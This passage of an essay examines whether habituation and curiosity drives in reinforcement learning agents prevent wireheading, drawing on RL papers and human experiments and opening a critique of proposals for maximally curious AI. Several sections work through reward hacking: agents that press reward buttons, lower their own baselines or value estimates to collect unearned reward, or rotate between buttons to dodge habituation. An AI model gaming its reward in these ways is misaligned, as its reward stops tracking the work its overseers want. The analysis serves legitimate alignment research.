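B = b₀ + γ(1 − α)B + γαX

Solving for B and subtracting it from X gives the discounted total of the felt rewards:

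X − B = X × (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − α)) − b₀/(1 − γ(1 − α))

The agent's behaviour affects only X, not the last term. X is multiplied by a positive fraction, so a policy with a higher raw total also has a higher felt total. With random rewards, the same holds for the averages. A wireheading policy that is best without habituation is therefore still best when habituation is added.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the fraction is 0.01/0.109, or 0.092. From a fresh start, the button has a raw total of 100 and a felt total of 9.2, while the job has 60 and 5.5. Each point of reward raises the next baseline by 0.1, the one after by 0.09, and so on. After discounting, these increases reduce the felt total by 0.908 points, whether the point came from the button or the job.

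Engineers already subtract moving baselines from rewards to help train agents. *Reward Centering* (2024) shows that common discounted methods can perform significantly better on tasks that never end if they subtract the average reward so far. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) describes a version that uses the same kind of moving average as here, and reports that reward centering improved performance on average in simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

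The ranking can change if the agent's life has a known end. Without discounting, a point received with k steps to go is worth 0.9ᵏ. Later points are worth more because the baseline has less time to catch up. A point on the last step keeps its full value, while a point ten steps earlier is worth 0.35. The agent would therefore give up some of its total reward to receive more of it near the end. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) cites experiments in which people similarly preferred rising payments to falling ones, even when their total income was lower. A known end does not stop the agent from pressing a button that is available at every step, since pressing it throughout still scores higher than doing the job throughout.

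### Happiness as a prediction error

A baseline that averages past rewards is a crude expectation, whereas a value function gives an agent different expectations in different situations. The agent's reward prediction error measures how far events exceed those expectations. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) propose defining an agent's happiness as this error, leaving aside whether the agent experiences anything. They argue that reward itself would be a poor definition because adding the same constant to every reward could make the agent arbitrarily happy without changing its problem.

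"A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents" divides happiness into payout and good news. Payout is the reward received at a step minus the reward expected for that step. Good news is the discounted change in the agent's expected future reward. In the paper's example, Mary gets an unexpected free drink on a flight and then hears that the engines have failed. If the drink is worth 1 point and the announcement lowers her expected future reward from 50 points to 5, then, ignoring discounting, her happiness is 1 − 45 = −44.

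Each part can come from luck or from pessimism. Suppose an agent earns the number shown on a fair die, which averages 3.5, but believes the die is loaded and expects 2.5. If it rolls a 5, its payout is 2.5 points, of which 1.5 come from luck and 1 from pessimism. The pessimism fades as the agent learns the true odds, and the luck averages out to zero. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero, however large its rewards are. An agent that knows the value of the best policy but follows another one has an expected happiness of zero or less, because it keeps doing worse than it knows is possible.

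This fits the hedonic treadmill, and Daswani and Leike cite studies of lottery winners and accident victims in which happiness mostly returned to its earlier level. Their own test used a smartphone experiment in which 18,420 people chose between sure rewards and gambles and reported their happiness every two or three rounds. The prediction-error model had an average correlation of 0.56 with the reports, compared with 0.59 for a model based on reward alone. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive because the expected reward in this game was close to zero, so the two models made similar predictions.

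### When expectations stay fixed

If an agent tries to maximise its total happiness and its value function V stays fixed, it behaves exactly like an ordinary agent. The discounted total of its prediction errors begins

r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀) + γ[r₁ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)] + …

The value of each later state is added once, on arrival, and subtracted once, on departure. As long as the values are bounded, this leaves only

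total happiness = total reward − V(s₀)

The agent cannot change V(s₀), the value it expected at the start, so to maximize its happiness it must collect as much reward as possible.

This is a case of a theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the same theorem that did not cover Wang's language models. A designer can choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move without changing which policies are best. Any other addition may change them in some environments. Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, that the addition lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, Φ(s), so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

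The moving baseline fits this form too, if the baseline counts as part of the state. With the numbers above,

x − b = 0.092x + γΦ(new b) − Φ(b), where Φ(b) = 9.17b

For example, on the first press of the button, the baseline goes from 0 to 0.1, and the right-hand side is 0.092 + 0.99 × 0.917 = 1. So the felt reward is a reduced version of the raw reward plus a term that cannot affect the agent's choices.

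At the opposite extreme, an agent could judge each plan by how happy it would be once its expectations had fully adjusted to that plan. Every plan would score zero, because Daswani and Leike's zero result holds for every policy. The agent would have no reason to prefer the button to the job, or either to doing nothing.

### Expectations that help an agent learn

Habituation may still be useful while an agent is learning. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested this with agents that looked for food in a grid world. The agents received a weighted sum of three rewards:

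- the task reward r, which was 1 for food, −1 for poison and 0 elsewhere
- an expectation reward, r − Q, where Q is the value the agent had learned for that action
- a comparison reward, r − ρ, where ρ is an aspiration level set by the designer

The researchers searched 1,330 combinations of weights, along with different aspiration levels and learning settings, to find the agents that collected the most task reward across 100 worlds. The table shows the average task reward collected by the best agent of each type.

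| World | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Small, agent moved away after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Large, agent moved away after each meal | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

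Most of the effect came from comparing each reward with the aspiration level. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant from every reward cannot change which policy is best, but it changes how the agent searches. With an aspiration level of 0.9, an empty square gives a reward of −0.9, so the agent soon assigns it a negative value. Squares it has not visited still have their starting value of 0, so it tries those next.

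An agent with optimistic starting values would do the same. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on learning as raising the agent's starting values by the potential. Deducting 0.9 per step with γ = 0.99 is equivalent to raising the starting values by 0.9/0.01 = 90. Wiewiora's result implies that comparison with a fixed aspiration level in an unending task can be reduced to optimistic starting values, although Dubey and colleagues report that comparison cannot be reduced in this way.

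The expectation reward helped most when the food moved. In a simple four-square world, an agent with only the task reward learned to value the food square at 100 and kept returning long after the food had gone. An agent with the comparison reward valued the square at 5, and one with both the comparison and expectation rewards valued it at 1.04, so these two stopped returning much sooner.

However, this form of habituation is not neutral. It subtracts the expected value of the action but does not add back the value of the next state, so the terms no longer cancel. If the expectation reward has a weight of 1 and the others 0, learning settles where

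Q = r − Q + γ × (value of next state)

which is the same as

Q = ½r + ½γ × (value of next state)

The agent therefore acts as if its discount factor were 0.495 instead of 0.99. Food 12 steps away, the average distance at the start in the small world, is worth 0.0002 of its immediate value to this agent, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary agent. The grid had only one kind of food, so a short-sighted agent had no smaller, nearer reward to choose instead. In a world with a weakly rewarding button close by and a more rewarding job further away, this agent would be more likely to choose the button than an agent that did not habituate.

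With an aspiration level of −0.1, every empty square gives a felt reward of 0.1, so the agent is rewarded without eating and will probably never find the food. In the large world, agents driven only by comparison became averse to the food because eating sent them back to squares with very negative values. One took three steps to reach food one step away. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through prevented the aversion.

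Dubey and colleagues treat felt reward as a rough measure of happiness, and by that measure the agents that collected the most food were usually somewhat unhappy. In a separate test with ten options whose rewards kept drifting, the best agent's aspirations rose at every step. Its felt reward kept falling, but it collected an average of 34,609 points, compared with 32,220 for an agent with only the task reward. The researchers list as a limitation that none of these agents could change its own aspirations or expectations.

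### Counting only gains, or only size

The ranking result holds only if losses count as much as gains. The table gives the long-run average felt reward per step for the moving baseline, again with α = 0.1, under other ways of counting them.

| What the agent counts | Always 1 | Alternating 1 and 0 | Fair coin, 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gains only | 0 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
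| Size, whatever the sign | 0 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Gains and losses, with the baseline reset to 0 each step | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If only gains over the baseline count, a steady reward eventually brings nothing. If the agent instead takes one point every other step, the baseline settles at 0.47 before each point and 0.53 after it. Each point then counts as a gain of 0.53 and each empty step as zero, for an average of 0.26 per step. Starting from a baseline of 0, the discounted total is 28.7 for alternating rewards and 9.2 for steady ones. The agent therefore gives up half its raw reward to keep its baseline low. Waiting two steps between points would bring less, 0.23 per step.

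Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) made a similar mistake in an early experiment, which Klassen describes. They trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal without punishing it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. With a potential-based reward, the agent would have lost whatever it gained by approaching the goal when it rode away again.

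Counting losses more heavily than gains prevents this. Over a full cycle, the gains and losses relative to the baseline are equal in size. If losses count 1.7 times as much, which is the average loss aversion in the smartphone experiment, the agent loses an average of 0.18 per step by alternating. But the agent then becomes too cautious, and would choose a steady reward of 0.5 over one that alternated between 1 and 0.2, although the second is higher on average.

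If only the size of the difference counts, the agent can keep collecting reward by flipping a coin that gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails. When the baseline is 0.7, the difference is 0.3 for heads and 0.7 for tails, an average of 0.5, and the average is the same for any other baseline between 0 and 1. Alternating 1s and 0s produce a slightly larger average difference, but only because the baseline is a moving average, which cannot learn the pattern. A value function that learned it would reduce the difference to zero, but no amount of learning would do that for the coin. The coin is therefore a version of the noisy television problem, with unpredictable rewards in place of unpredictable pictures.

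Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues (2019) deliberately used this version of the drive in *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL*. Their method, QXplore, trains two policies on shared experience, one to maximise the task reward and the other to maximise the absolute error in the first policy's reward predictions. The second policy therefore seeks out states where rewards are either better or worse than the first policy predicted.

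QXplore and random network distillation, which rewards unfamiliar observations, did about equally well at getting a simulated runner to find a reward for covering a certain distance. QXplore did much better on tasks where novelty is a poor guide, such as using a robot arm to move an object to a position that changes in each episode. It also did better in a version of the running task where the runner lost a point per step after leaving the starting area, until it reached a reward of 100 per step. A version of QXplore that counted bad surprises as negative still learned the original running task, but less well.

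Late in training, the exploring policy, which had learned to reach the reward, began running up to the threshold and stopping just short, or crossing it and running back. It earned less reward this way but caused larger prediction errors. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe it as "bored". Its behaviour did no harm, because the other policy kept collecting the reward reliably and learned more about the threshold from these runs. When they made a single policy pursue both aims, it found the reward sooner but ended up earning less.

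Keeping the two drives in separate policies protects well during training in a simulator, but less well when exploration itself has consequences. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that their method may take risks, since disasters also cause large prediction errors. The rewards in their robot tasks followed fixed rules, so the experiments do not show how the exploring policy would behave when rewards depend on a coin flip.

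### Lowering the baseline

An agent that can change its own expectations can beat them more easily by lowering them. If it resets its baseline to 0 before every press of the button, each press earns a full point, as the first one did. With a baseline of −1, it earns one point per step for doing nothing, and with a baseline of −10 it earns ten.

Daswani and Leike describe the same trick for a value function. An agent that fixes its estimate for every situation below the lowest possible value will be happy at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and an estimate of −100 everywhere, its happiness is r − 99 + 100 = r + 1. But an agent normally uses its value estimates to choose actions, and it cannot use estimates that are the same everywhere to work out which action is better. Daswani and Leike conclude that the agent would not do anything sensible.

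Ordinary pessimism does not reliably make an agent happy either. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can stay where it is and get nothing, or lose 1 point once and then receive 2 points per step. A pessimistic agent never tries the second option, so its happiness stays at zero. An optimistic agent is unhappy for one step and then happy until it learns to expect the 2 points.

They also argue that an agent stops being a reinforcement learner once it makes its own happiness the goal. This is right for an agent that can choose its expectations, because it can raise its happiness without earning more reward. It is too strong for an agent with fixed expectations, which seeks exactly the same thing as an ordinary agent.

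An agent can also gain unearned reward in small steps, by lowering its estimate of a state between arriving and leaving. According to the notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the 1999 theorem to potentials that change over time. But the terms still cancel only if the agent subtracts the same value on leaving a state that it added on arriving. Suppose it arrives in a state it values at 10 and adds 10 to its reward, then lowers its estimate to 4 and subtracts only 4 when it leaves. Ignoring discounting, it keeps 6 points it never earned. An agent that could repeatedly raise its estimate before arriving and lower it before leaving would gain reward each time.

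Gershman proposes that agents choose their own goals by expected prediction error, and argues that they can't easily game this drive by deceiving themselves. If an agent made everything rewarding, it would soon come to expect the reward, and its prediction errors would vanish. If it slowed its learning to keep the errors large, it would achieve less. The first point holds as long as the agent's expectations keep adapting, and the second depends on how much the agent loses by learning slowly.

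If a goal is worth 10 points and the agent expects 8, the expected prediction error is 2. If the agent forgot what it knew, expected 0 and performed half as well as a result, the expected prediction error would be 5. Self-deception would therefore increase the agent's reward while halving the value it obtained. Gershman also considers a mixed drive, which gives weight w to value and 1 − w to prediction error. Lowering the estimate by one point then adds only 1 − w points to the reward. A footnote suggests that people may differ in this weight, and therefore in how prone they are to deceive themselves.

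People whose expectations are too high may avoid learning the truth. Gershman cites evidence that people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. An agent with fixed estimates, however, gains nothing by avoiding bad news. Suppose it expects 10 points that will never come. If it finds out now, it has one prediction error of −10. If it never finds out, it has an error of 0 + 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 at every step, and the discounted sum of these errors is also −10. The agent would gain from ignorance only if it overlooked these small errors or adjusted to them without counting them.

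Forgetting resembles the delusion box, except that the agent changes what it expects instead of what it sees. Protecting the baseline is therefore as important as protecting the reward signal. Capping the total reward may not be enough, as it was not for Wang's language models. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents a capped reward for relieving needs that built up over time. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when they also had an easy action that reset the needs, although solving the task would have earned them more reward.

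### What counts as the same thing?

An agent's preferences can change if it has a separate baseline for each activity, but not if it has one baseline for everything. Gershman's agent has a separate expectation for each goal. Suppose goal A has a value of 0.9 and the agent expects 0.9, while goal B has a value of 0.6 and the agent expects 0.2. An agent that maximised value would always choose A, but Gershman's chooses B because the expected error is 0.4 for B and zero for A. Once it has learned B's value, that error is also zero and the agent moves on, which is the behaviour habituation was meant to produce.

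The same happens with a single wireheading button if it has its own baseline. Suppose the baseline moves 10% of the way towards 1 with each press and 10% of the way back to 0 with each step spent elsewhere. Suppose also that the agent's felt reward comes only from its current activity. If the agent presses the button at every step, its felt reward falls towards zero, and any other activity it has not yet habituated to becomes more rewarding.

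But the agent can rotate between several buttons, giving each one time to recover. With two buttons it gets 0.53 points per step indefinitely, with five 0.84, and with ten 0.94. Five or ten buttons therefore give more points than the useful job, which gives 0.6 per step even when it is new.

Trivial differences between buttons are also enough. If the agent treats each shade of light as a new activity, it will earn a full point every time it presses a single button whose light changes shade slightly with each press. Whether the agent habituates therefore depends on which experiences it puts in the same category.

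Yudkowsky, who proposed the encryption device as an objection to compression progress, discusses this problem in the essay *In Praise of Boredom*. Playing one level of a video game forever should be boring, even if the pixels have a slightly different colour each time. But people should not tire of breathing, or of changing their beliefs when they see new evidence, although they do both constantly. Yudkowsky suggests seeking novelty between these two extremes, in activities that teach us something we did not know.

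If the agent's categories are too broad, all activities share a baseline and its ranking of policies does not change. If they are too narrow, nothing repeats and no pleasure fades. Only categories of intermediate width make an agent leave one activity for another. Even then, it will tire of useful work as readily as of the button unless the designer exempts the work. To use habituation, the designer therefore has to judge what matters, much as with the weights that Looks wanted to add to compression progress. An agent that could revise its own categories could also reset its baselines by doing so.

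Yudkowsky does not expect an arbitrary intelligent agent to get bored as people do. An agent that wanted only to make paperclips would first look for better methods, then use the best one repeatedly as improvements became harder to find. People value novelty for its own sake, even where seeking it is not the most efficient way to explore. If aliens counted fewer things as the same than we do, much of their civilisation might look to us like endless repetition.

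A commenter on the essay objects that efficient searchers get bored too. Any agent exploring a large and mostly unknown space of options should avoid sampling the same region repeatedly, and this tendency is effectively boredom. On this view, the paperclip maker stops being bored only because it has run out of things to discover. Boredom would then be useful to almost any agent, not peculiar to human evolution.

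The objection is sound for an agent that is still searching, and the exploration bonuses in earlier sections are attempts to build this kind of boredom. But such boredom does not prevent wireheading. An efficient searcher avoids repetition because it may find something better elsewhere. Once it has found a button that gives the highest possible reward, it has no reason to look further, so boredom will not stop it from pressing the button repeatedly.

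## What people do when faced with noise or with nothing to do

The two best-known traps for surprise-based drives are watching noise and withdrawing to a dark room. Psychologists have tested people in situations close to both. In their experiments, adults could click through random pictures, choose a game that nobody can learn, or give themselves electric shocks while spending 15 minutes thinking, and infants could look away from a screen.

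### Searching among random pictures

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people search for money in a task that included a kind of noisy television. Participants saw one picture at a time with three grey disks below it, and clicked a disk to move to another picture. The right clicks led through six pictures to a prize, while wrong ones led to two "trap" pictures, from which the only way out was back to the start. One disk at the fourth picture led to the noisy television, a set of 50 other pictures. At each of these, one disk always led back to the fourth picture, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random.

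The researchers told participants that there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to find a prize five times. But each participant found the same prize in every round, because the chance of reaching either of the other two was about one in a hundred million. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 kept finding the 2-franc prize, 19 the 3-franc prize and 17 the 4-franc prize. The 2-franc group therefore had a reason to keep searching after the first round, while the 4-franc group did not.

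During the first round, people learned to avoid the traps, but the share of their time spent in the random region rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half to the second. Once they had found the prize, they could have returned to it in six clicks or fewer, but many didn't. The less their prize was worth, the longer they searched and the more of that time they spent in the random region (both correlations were about −0.5). The 2-franc group searched about as long in the last round as in the second. Even some people in the 4-franc group kept going back to the random pictures.

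The participants had not simply lost their way. When later asked to draw the connections between pictures, at least 75% drew any given link on the path, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. They also did not get stuck as artificial agents do. Modirshanechi and colleagues report that the median participant took fewer than 100 actions per round, whereas more than half of the simulated agents that sought only surprise were still in the random region after 3,000 actions in the last round.

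### Novelty, surprise or information?

The random region separates three drives that would otherwise produce similar behaviour. Like the coin in the earlier room, it keeps producing surprisal (log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits per random click) while the information gain falls towards zero. In this study, a picture's novelty is minus the logarithm of its share of all the pictures seen so far. If someone has seen 500 pictures, including the fourth picture on the path 40 times and a certain random picture twice, the novelty is 3.6 bits for the path picture and 8.0 bits for the random one. The random pictures stay novel because there are so many of them.

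A poster on the same study, *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal* (2023), compares the 2-franc group with simulations run before the researchers had any data. From the second round to the fifth, searches became longer for simulated agents that sought only novelty or only surprise, and shorter for those that sought only information (a correlation of −0.59 with the round number). For people the correlation was 0.09, so none of the three drives alone predicted how their searches would change.

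The researchers then fitted models that combined each drive with a desire for money, and let the balance between the two depend on the prize. They fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty model did best for most people, followed by the information-gain model. The novelty model predicted over 40% of individual clicks in the first round and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. The information-gain model did worse even though the fitted models could forget, which gives an information-seeker a reason to keep coming back because it never quite finishes learning.

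Each model has about 27 adjustable parameters, so this is better evidence about which drive best describes people's clicks than about what happens in their heads. Modirshanechi and colleagues say much the same. In their preprint, *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration*, they called novelty the dominant drive of exploration in the experiment, but in the published paper they call it a candidate. They also suggest in the preprint that people might rely on novelty because it only requires keeping track of how often they have seen things, whereas calculating information gain requires a model of how the environment works.

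The main rival explanation is that the 2-franc group searched the random region because they hoped to find a larger prize there. They knew that better prizes existed and had not found them on the path, so the random region was the obvious place to look. Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that it was economically rational for this group to go on searching, and object only to how much of the search went into the random region. They also tested a model with no intrinsic reward, in which only the hope of a larger prize drives the search, and it fitted less well. But that model predicts that people will abandon the region after enough failures, and a person who trusts the experimenter and has ruled out everywhere else might reasonably keep searching it indefinitely.

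The 4-franc group is a cleaner test, because its members already had the best prize. But it contained only 17 people, and only some of them lingered. Those who did were choosing to see new pictures, which differs from watching static on a screen. The researchers compare their behavior to switching channels or scrolling through videos on social media.

### A game that nobody can learn

*Novelty is not surprise*, which studied a similar task without the random region, also found that novelty best explained people's exploration. It suggests that this may depend on the goal. Looking for places one has rarely visited is a natural way to find a hidden reward, but someone asked to draw an accurate map might do better to seek uncertainty.

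In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) directly varied the goal people were given. Their 382 online participants played four guessing games, each with its own family of cartoon monsters. Players guessed which of two foods a monster liked, then saw the answer. In three families, the monster's appearance determined which food it liked, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answer was random. After 15 compulsory guesses in each game, players made 250 more in whichever games they chose. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could play as they wished.

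| Game | Told to learn | Free to play |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Second | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Hardest learnable | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The players who were trying to learn spent the most time on the noisy game, though not necessarily because noise attracted them. Nobody had told them that this fourth game was unlearnable, and they expected a test on it, so a conscientious student would have kept trying. The free players spent slightly less than a quarter of their time on it, close to what random choice would give.

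To see what guided these choices, Ten and colleagues gave each game a score:

score = w₁ × success rate + w₂ × recent change in success rate

The researchers calculated both quantities from the player's last 15 guesses in that game and fitted the two weights to each player. The full formula fitted better than either quantity alone for 71% of the players told to learn and 74% of the free players. So most people's choices depended on learning progress as well as difficulty.

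Progress must have put off many players while attracting others, though, because its average normalised weight was only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.63. The instructions had no measurable effect on this weight, but they did change the weight on success. It averaged 0.26 for free players, who preferred games they did well at, and −0.23 for those told to learn, who preferred games they did badly at.

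Among players guided mainly by progress, 64% mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35% of those guided mainly by a preference for failure. The second group drifted to the random game after about 80 guesses. The researchers selected both groups by their fitted weights, so the comparison does not prove that following progress caused the better results.

Progress is also hard to see in so few guesses. If a player of the random game compares seven guesses with the next eight, the two success rates will typically differ by about 26 percentage points through luck alone. The same kind of accidental progress misled artificial agents. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the usual formula for progress may be suboptimal and that new experiments are needed to distinguish between the different versions.

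*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, independently supports the general idea. People in the study could move between environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. They were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. When they left, both the progress they expected and how new an environment looked influenced where they went next.

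### When infants look away

Infants can't follow instructions or be motivated by payment, so their attention gives a simpler test. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of animated boxes. Each box opened repeatedly and was either empty or contained a toy. The probability of a toy was fixed for each box but differed between boxes. A display ended when the infant looked away for a full second.

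The researchers calculated the surprisal of every event for an ideal learner that counts what it has seen, using the same rule as the agent with the lamp, the lock and the coin. If a toy has appeared ten times out of ten, its next appearance has a probability of 11/12 and a surprisal of 0.13 bits, while an empty box has a surprisal of 3.6 bits. Infants were most likely to look away at events with very low or very high surprisal, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, a probability of 0.42.

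In this experiment the effect was small and barely significant (p = 0.049). An event two standard deviations from the average surprisal raised the chance of looking away by about 23%. The effect was considerably stronger in a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes on the screen at once. In both, the researchers had to discard more than a fifth of the trials because the eye tracker stopped detecting the infant's eyes, and their analysis did not allow for differences between individual infants.

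The left side of this curve is evidence against a preference for dark rooms, since infants turn away from what they can already predict. Kidd and colleagues suggest that the right side reflects avoidance of events that may be unlearnable, but their first experiment doesn't establish this. If a box holds the toy half the time, at random, each event carries about 1 bit, close to the level that held infants' attention best. An event can carry 3 bits or more only if it breaks the pattern of a fairly regular sequence. The infants were therefore turning away from rare exceptions, and an endless random sequence, like a series of coin tosses, might have held their attention well.

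Gerken and colleagues tested learnability more directly in a 2011 experiment, cited by Altmann and colleagues (2024), in which infants disengaged from unlearnable sequences. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites evidence that the preference for medium complexity also appears in children and in adults looking at images, and gives the usual explanation that such material is the most learnable.

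### Fifteen minutes with a button

Sun and Firestone imagined a person leaving a dark room that met every bodily need. In the closest experiment to this, *Just Think* (2014), the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked 55 students to sit alone in a lit room for 15 minutes and entertain themselves with their thoughts. The students could also press a button for an electric shock, which they had already felt. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) reports that 76% had said they would pay to avoid another shock, but 25 of the 55 pressed the button anyway. Most of the 25 pressed it once or twice, though one student took 190 shocks.

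Wilson and colleagues concluded that thinking on demand is so difficult and unpleasant that a shock can be a relief. Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, reply that the students spent nearly all of the 15 minutes thinking. They report that 57% never shocked themselves and only 17% did so more than twice, though these figures seem to cover only those who would have paid to avoid the shock. In *Would you fund this movie?* (2014), Wilson's team answers that it had first expected people to enjoy their thoughts, and changed its mind when they did not enjoy them much even with time to prepare.

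Eder and colleagues repeated the shock experiment four times, with a stronger shock that they adjusted until each person found it slightly painful.

| Buttons | People | Shocked themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, familiar, strong and random shocks | 70 | 88.6% |
| The same, after trying each one | 59 | 79.7% |
| No shock, mild, familiar and strong | 34 | 88.2% |
| One shock, with or without topics to think about | 91 | 59.3% |

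Escape from thought is a poor explanation for the shocks. In the third experiment, people pressed the mild button most, but nearly everyone also gave themselves stronger shocks when a harmless button was within reach, which a wish for distraction alone would not explain. In the fourth experiment, giving people pleasant topics to think about did not significantly reduce the shocks, and unpleasant topics did not significantly increase them. People also rated the thinking period as slightly pleasant on average in the first three experiments.

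Eder and colleagues favour curiosity, and their timing data support this. In the two experiments that recorded timing, people pressed most in the first few minutes and less later, whereas growing boredom would have produced the opposite pattern. Their other evidence is weaker. They argue that trying the shocks beforehand satisfied some of the curiosity, because the share of people who shocked themselves fell from 88.6% to 79.7%. But they appear to have tested this difference as if the first figure were exact. Allowing for chance in both experiments, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the median number of shocks rose from 10 to 22.

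People may be especially drawn to uncertain shocks. PsyPost describes an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan in which 54 students waiting for a study to begin could pass the time by clicking prank pens. They clicked pens that might give a shock more often than pens that certainly would or certainly wouldn't. But when Eder and colleagues offered a button that gave a shock of random strength, people did not prefer it. One possible reason is that people wanted information rather than surprise. A click shows whether a particular pen gives a shock, but repeated presses don't make a randomly varying button more predictable.

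### Slot machines

A slot machine resembles the noisy television, but with money at stake. Its outcomes are random, players can get a new one every few seconds, and some people find it very hard to stop. In 2003, Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that were waiting for juice. When the juice arrived, the neurons responded more strongly the less likely it had been, as a reward prediction error should. Their activity also rose slowly during the wait, most of all when there was a 50% chance of juice. If that rise is itself rewarding, uncertainty could make gambling attractive apart from any winnings. Niv, Duff and Dayan argued in 2005 that the rise may come from averaging ordinary prediction errors over many trials, in which case it is not a separate signal of uncertainty.

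Suppose a machine costs 1 point to play and pays out 9 points one time in ten, so the player loses 0.1 points per play on average. For a player who knows the odds, a win is a prediction error of +8.1 and a loss is one of −0.9. These errors average zero, so the machine brings no lasting happiness in Daswani and Leike's sense. A player who counted only the positive errors, or who counted the size of each error and ignored its sign, would keep playing, but most people feel losses more keenly than gains.

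Surprisal explains even less, since a player who wanted it would do better to stay at home and toss a coin.

The hope of winning explains more of people's gambling than a drive towards noise does. The result of a single play varies by about 2.7 points around its average, so a player would need roughly 2,900 plays before a loss of 0.1 points per play stood out from luck by two standard errors. Until then, a player may believe that the machine pays simply by misjudging the odds. Real machines also add lights, sounds and near misses, and some people play to forget their troubles. Gambling is therefore weak evidence that people seek unpredictability for its own sake.

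In simpler games of chance, however, people can lose money by choosing new options. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Gershman and Niv in which people could choose a familiar option that paid half the time or a new one from a setting where options had paid only 20% of the time. They chose the new one on more than 40% of trials.

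### Which drives fit

No single drive accounts for all these results. A pure drive to avoid surprise fits worst, since adults press buttons that hurt them and infants look away from what they can predict. Defenders of the free energy principle can answer that people expect stimulation, but that answer would fit almost any result these studies could have produced. A pure drive for surprisal fits only slightly better, because people with that drive would stay with the random pictures indefinitely and prefer the random shock to the alternatives.

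A mixture of novelty and learning progress best fits what people do, with the balance depending on the task. Dubey and Griffiths's *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* may explain why, by proposing that people are curious about whatever will be most useful to know later. When what someone meets next is unrelated to what they have met before, the most useful thing to learn about is whatever they know least about, so novelty is a good guide. When familiar things tend to recur, it is more useful to work on things they half know, which produces a preference for medium complexity. The amount of uncertainty seems to matter too. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* finds that people approach uncertainty up to a point and avoid it beyond that.

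Much of the evidence that people are attracted to noise could have another explanation. The 2-franc group had two missing prizes to look for, and the players told to learn had a test to prepare for. To remove these reasons, researchers could tell people that they already had the best prize and that the remaining pictures came up at random, then charge them a little for each click. The 17 people in the 4-franc group came closest to these conditions, but nobody told them that the region was random, and their extra clicks took time but no money.

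## The proposal to make advanced AI maximally curious

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a safeguard for AI that is far more intelligent than people. When he launched his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He argued that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*), and that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably less interesting than people. He had presented the idea as TruthGPT three months earlier, in an interview that Fox News reported in *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*.

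Musk's argument has changed little since. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want humanity to continue, because it would want to know where humanity will go. He said much the same to the biographer Walter Isaacson in an interview broadcast in October 2026, which TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) translates into Chinese.

Schmidhuber, who built the first artificially curious systems, has long held a similar view. He has said in interviews that curious machines would be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them, at least until they fully understood it.

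The argument needs five premises:

1. Developers can build an AI whose overriding goal is to satisfy its curiosity.
2. Such an AI would find people more interesting than anything it could put in their place.
3. It would therefore keep people alive.
4. Keeping them alive would mean leaving them free to prosper.
5. People would stay interesting however well the AI came to understand them.

### Interesting compared with what?

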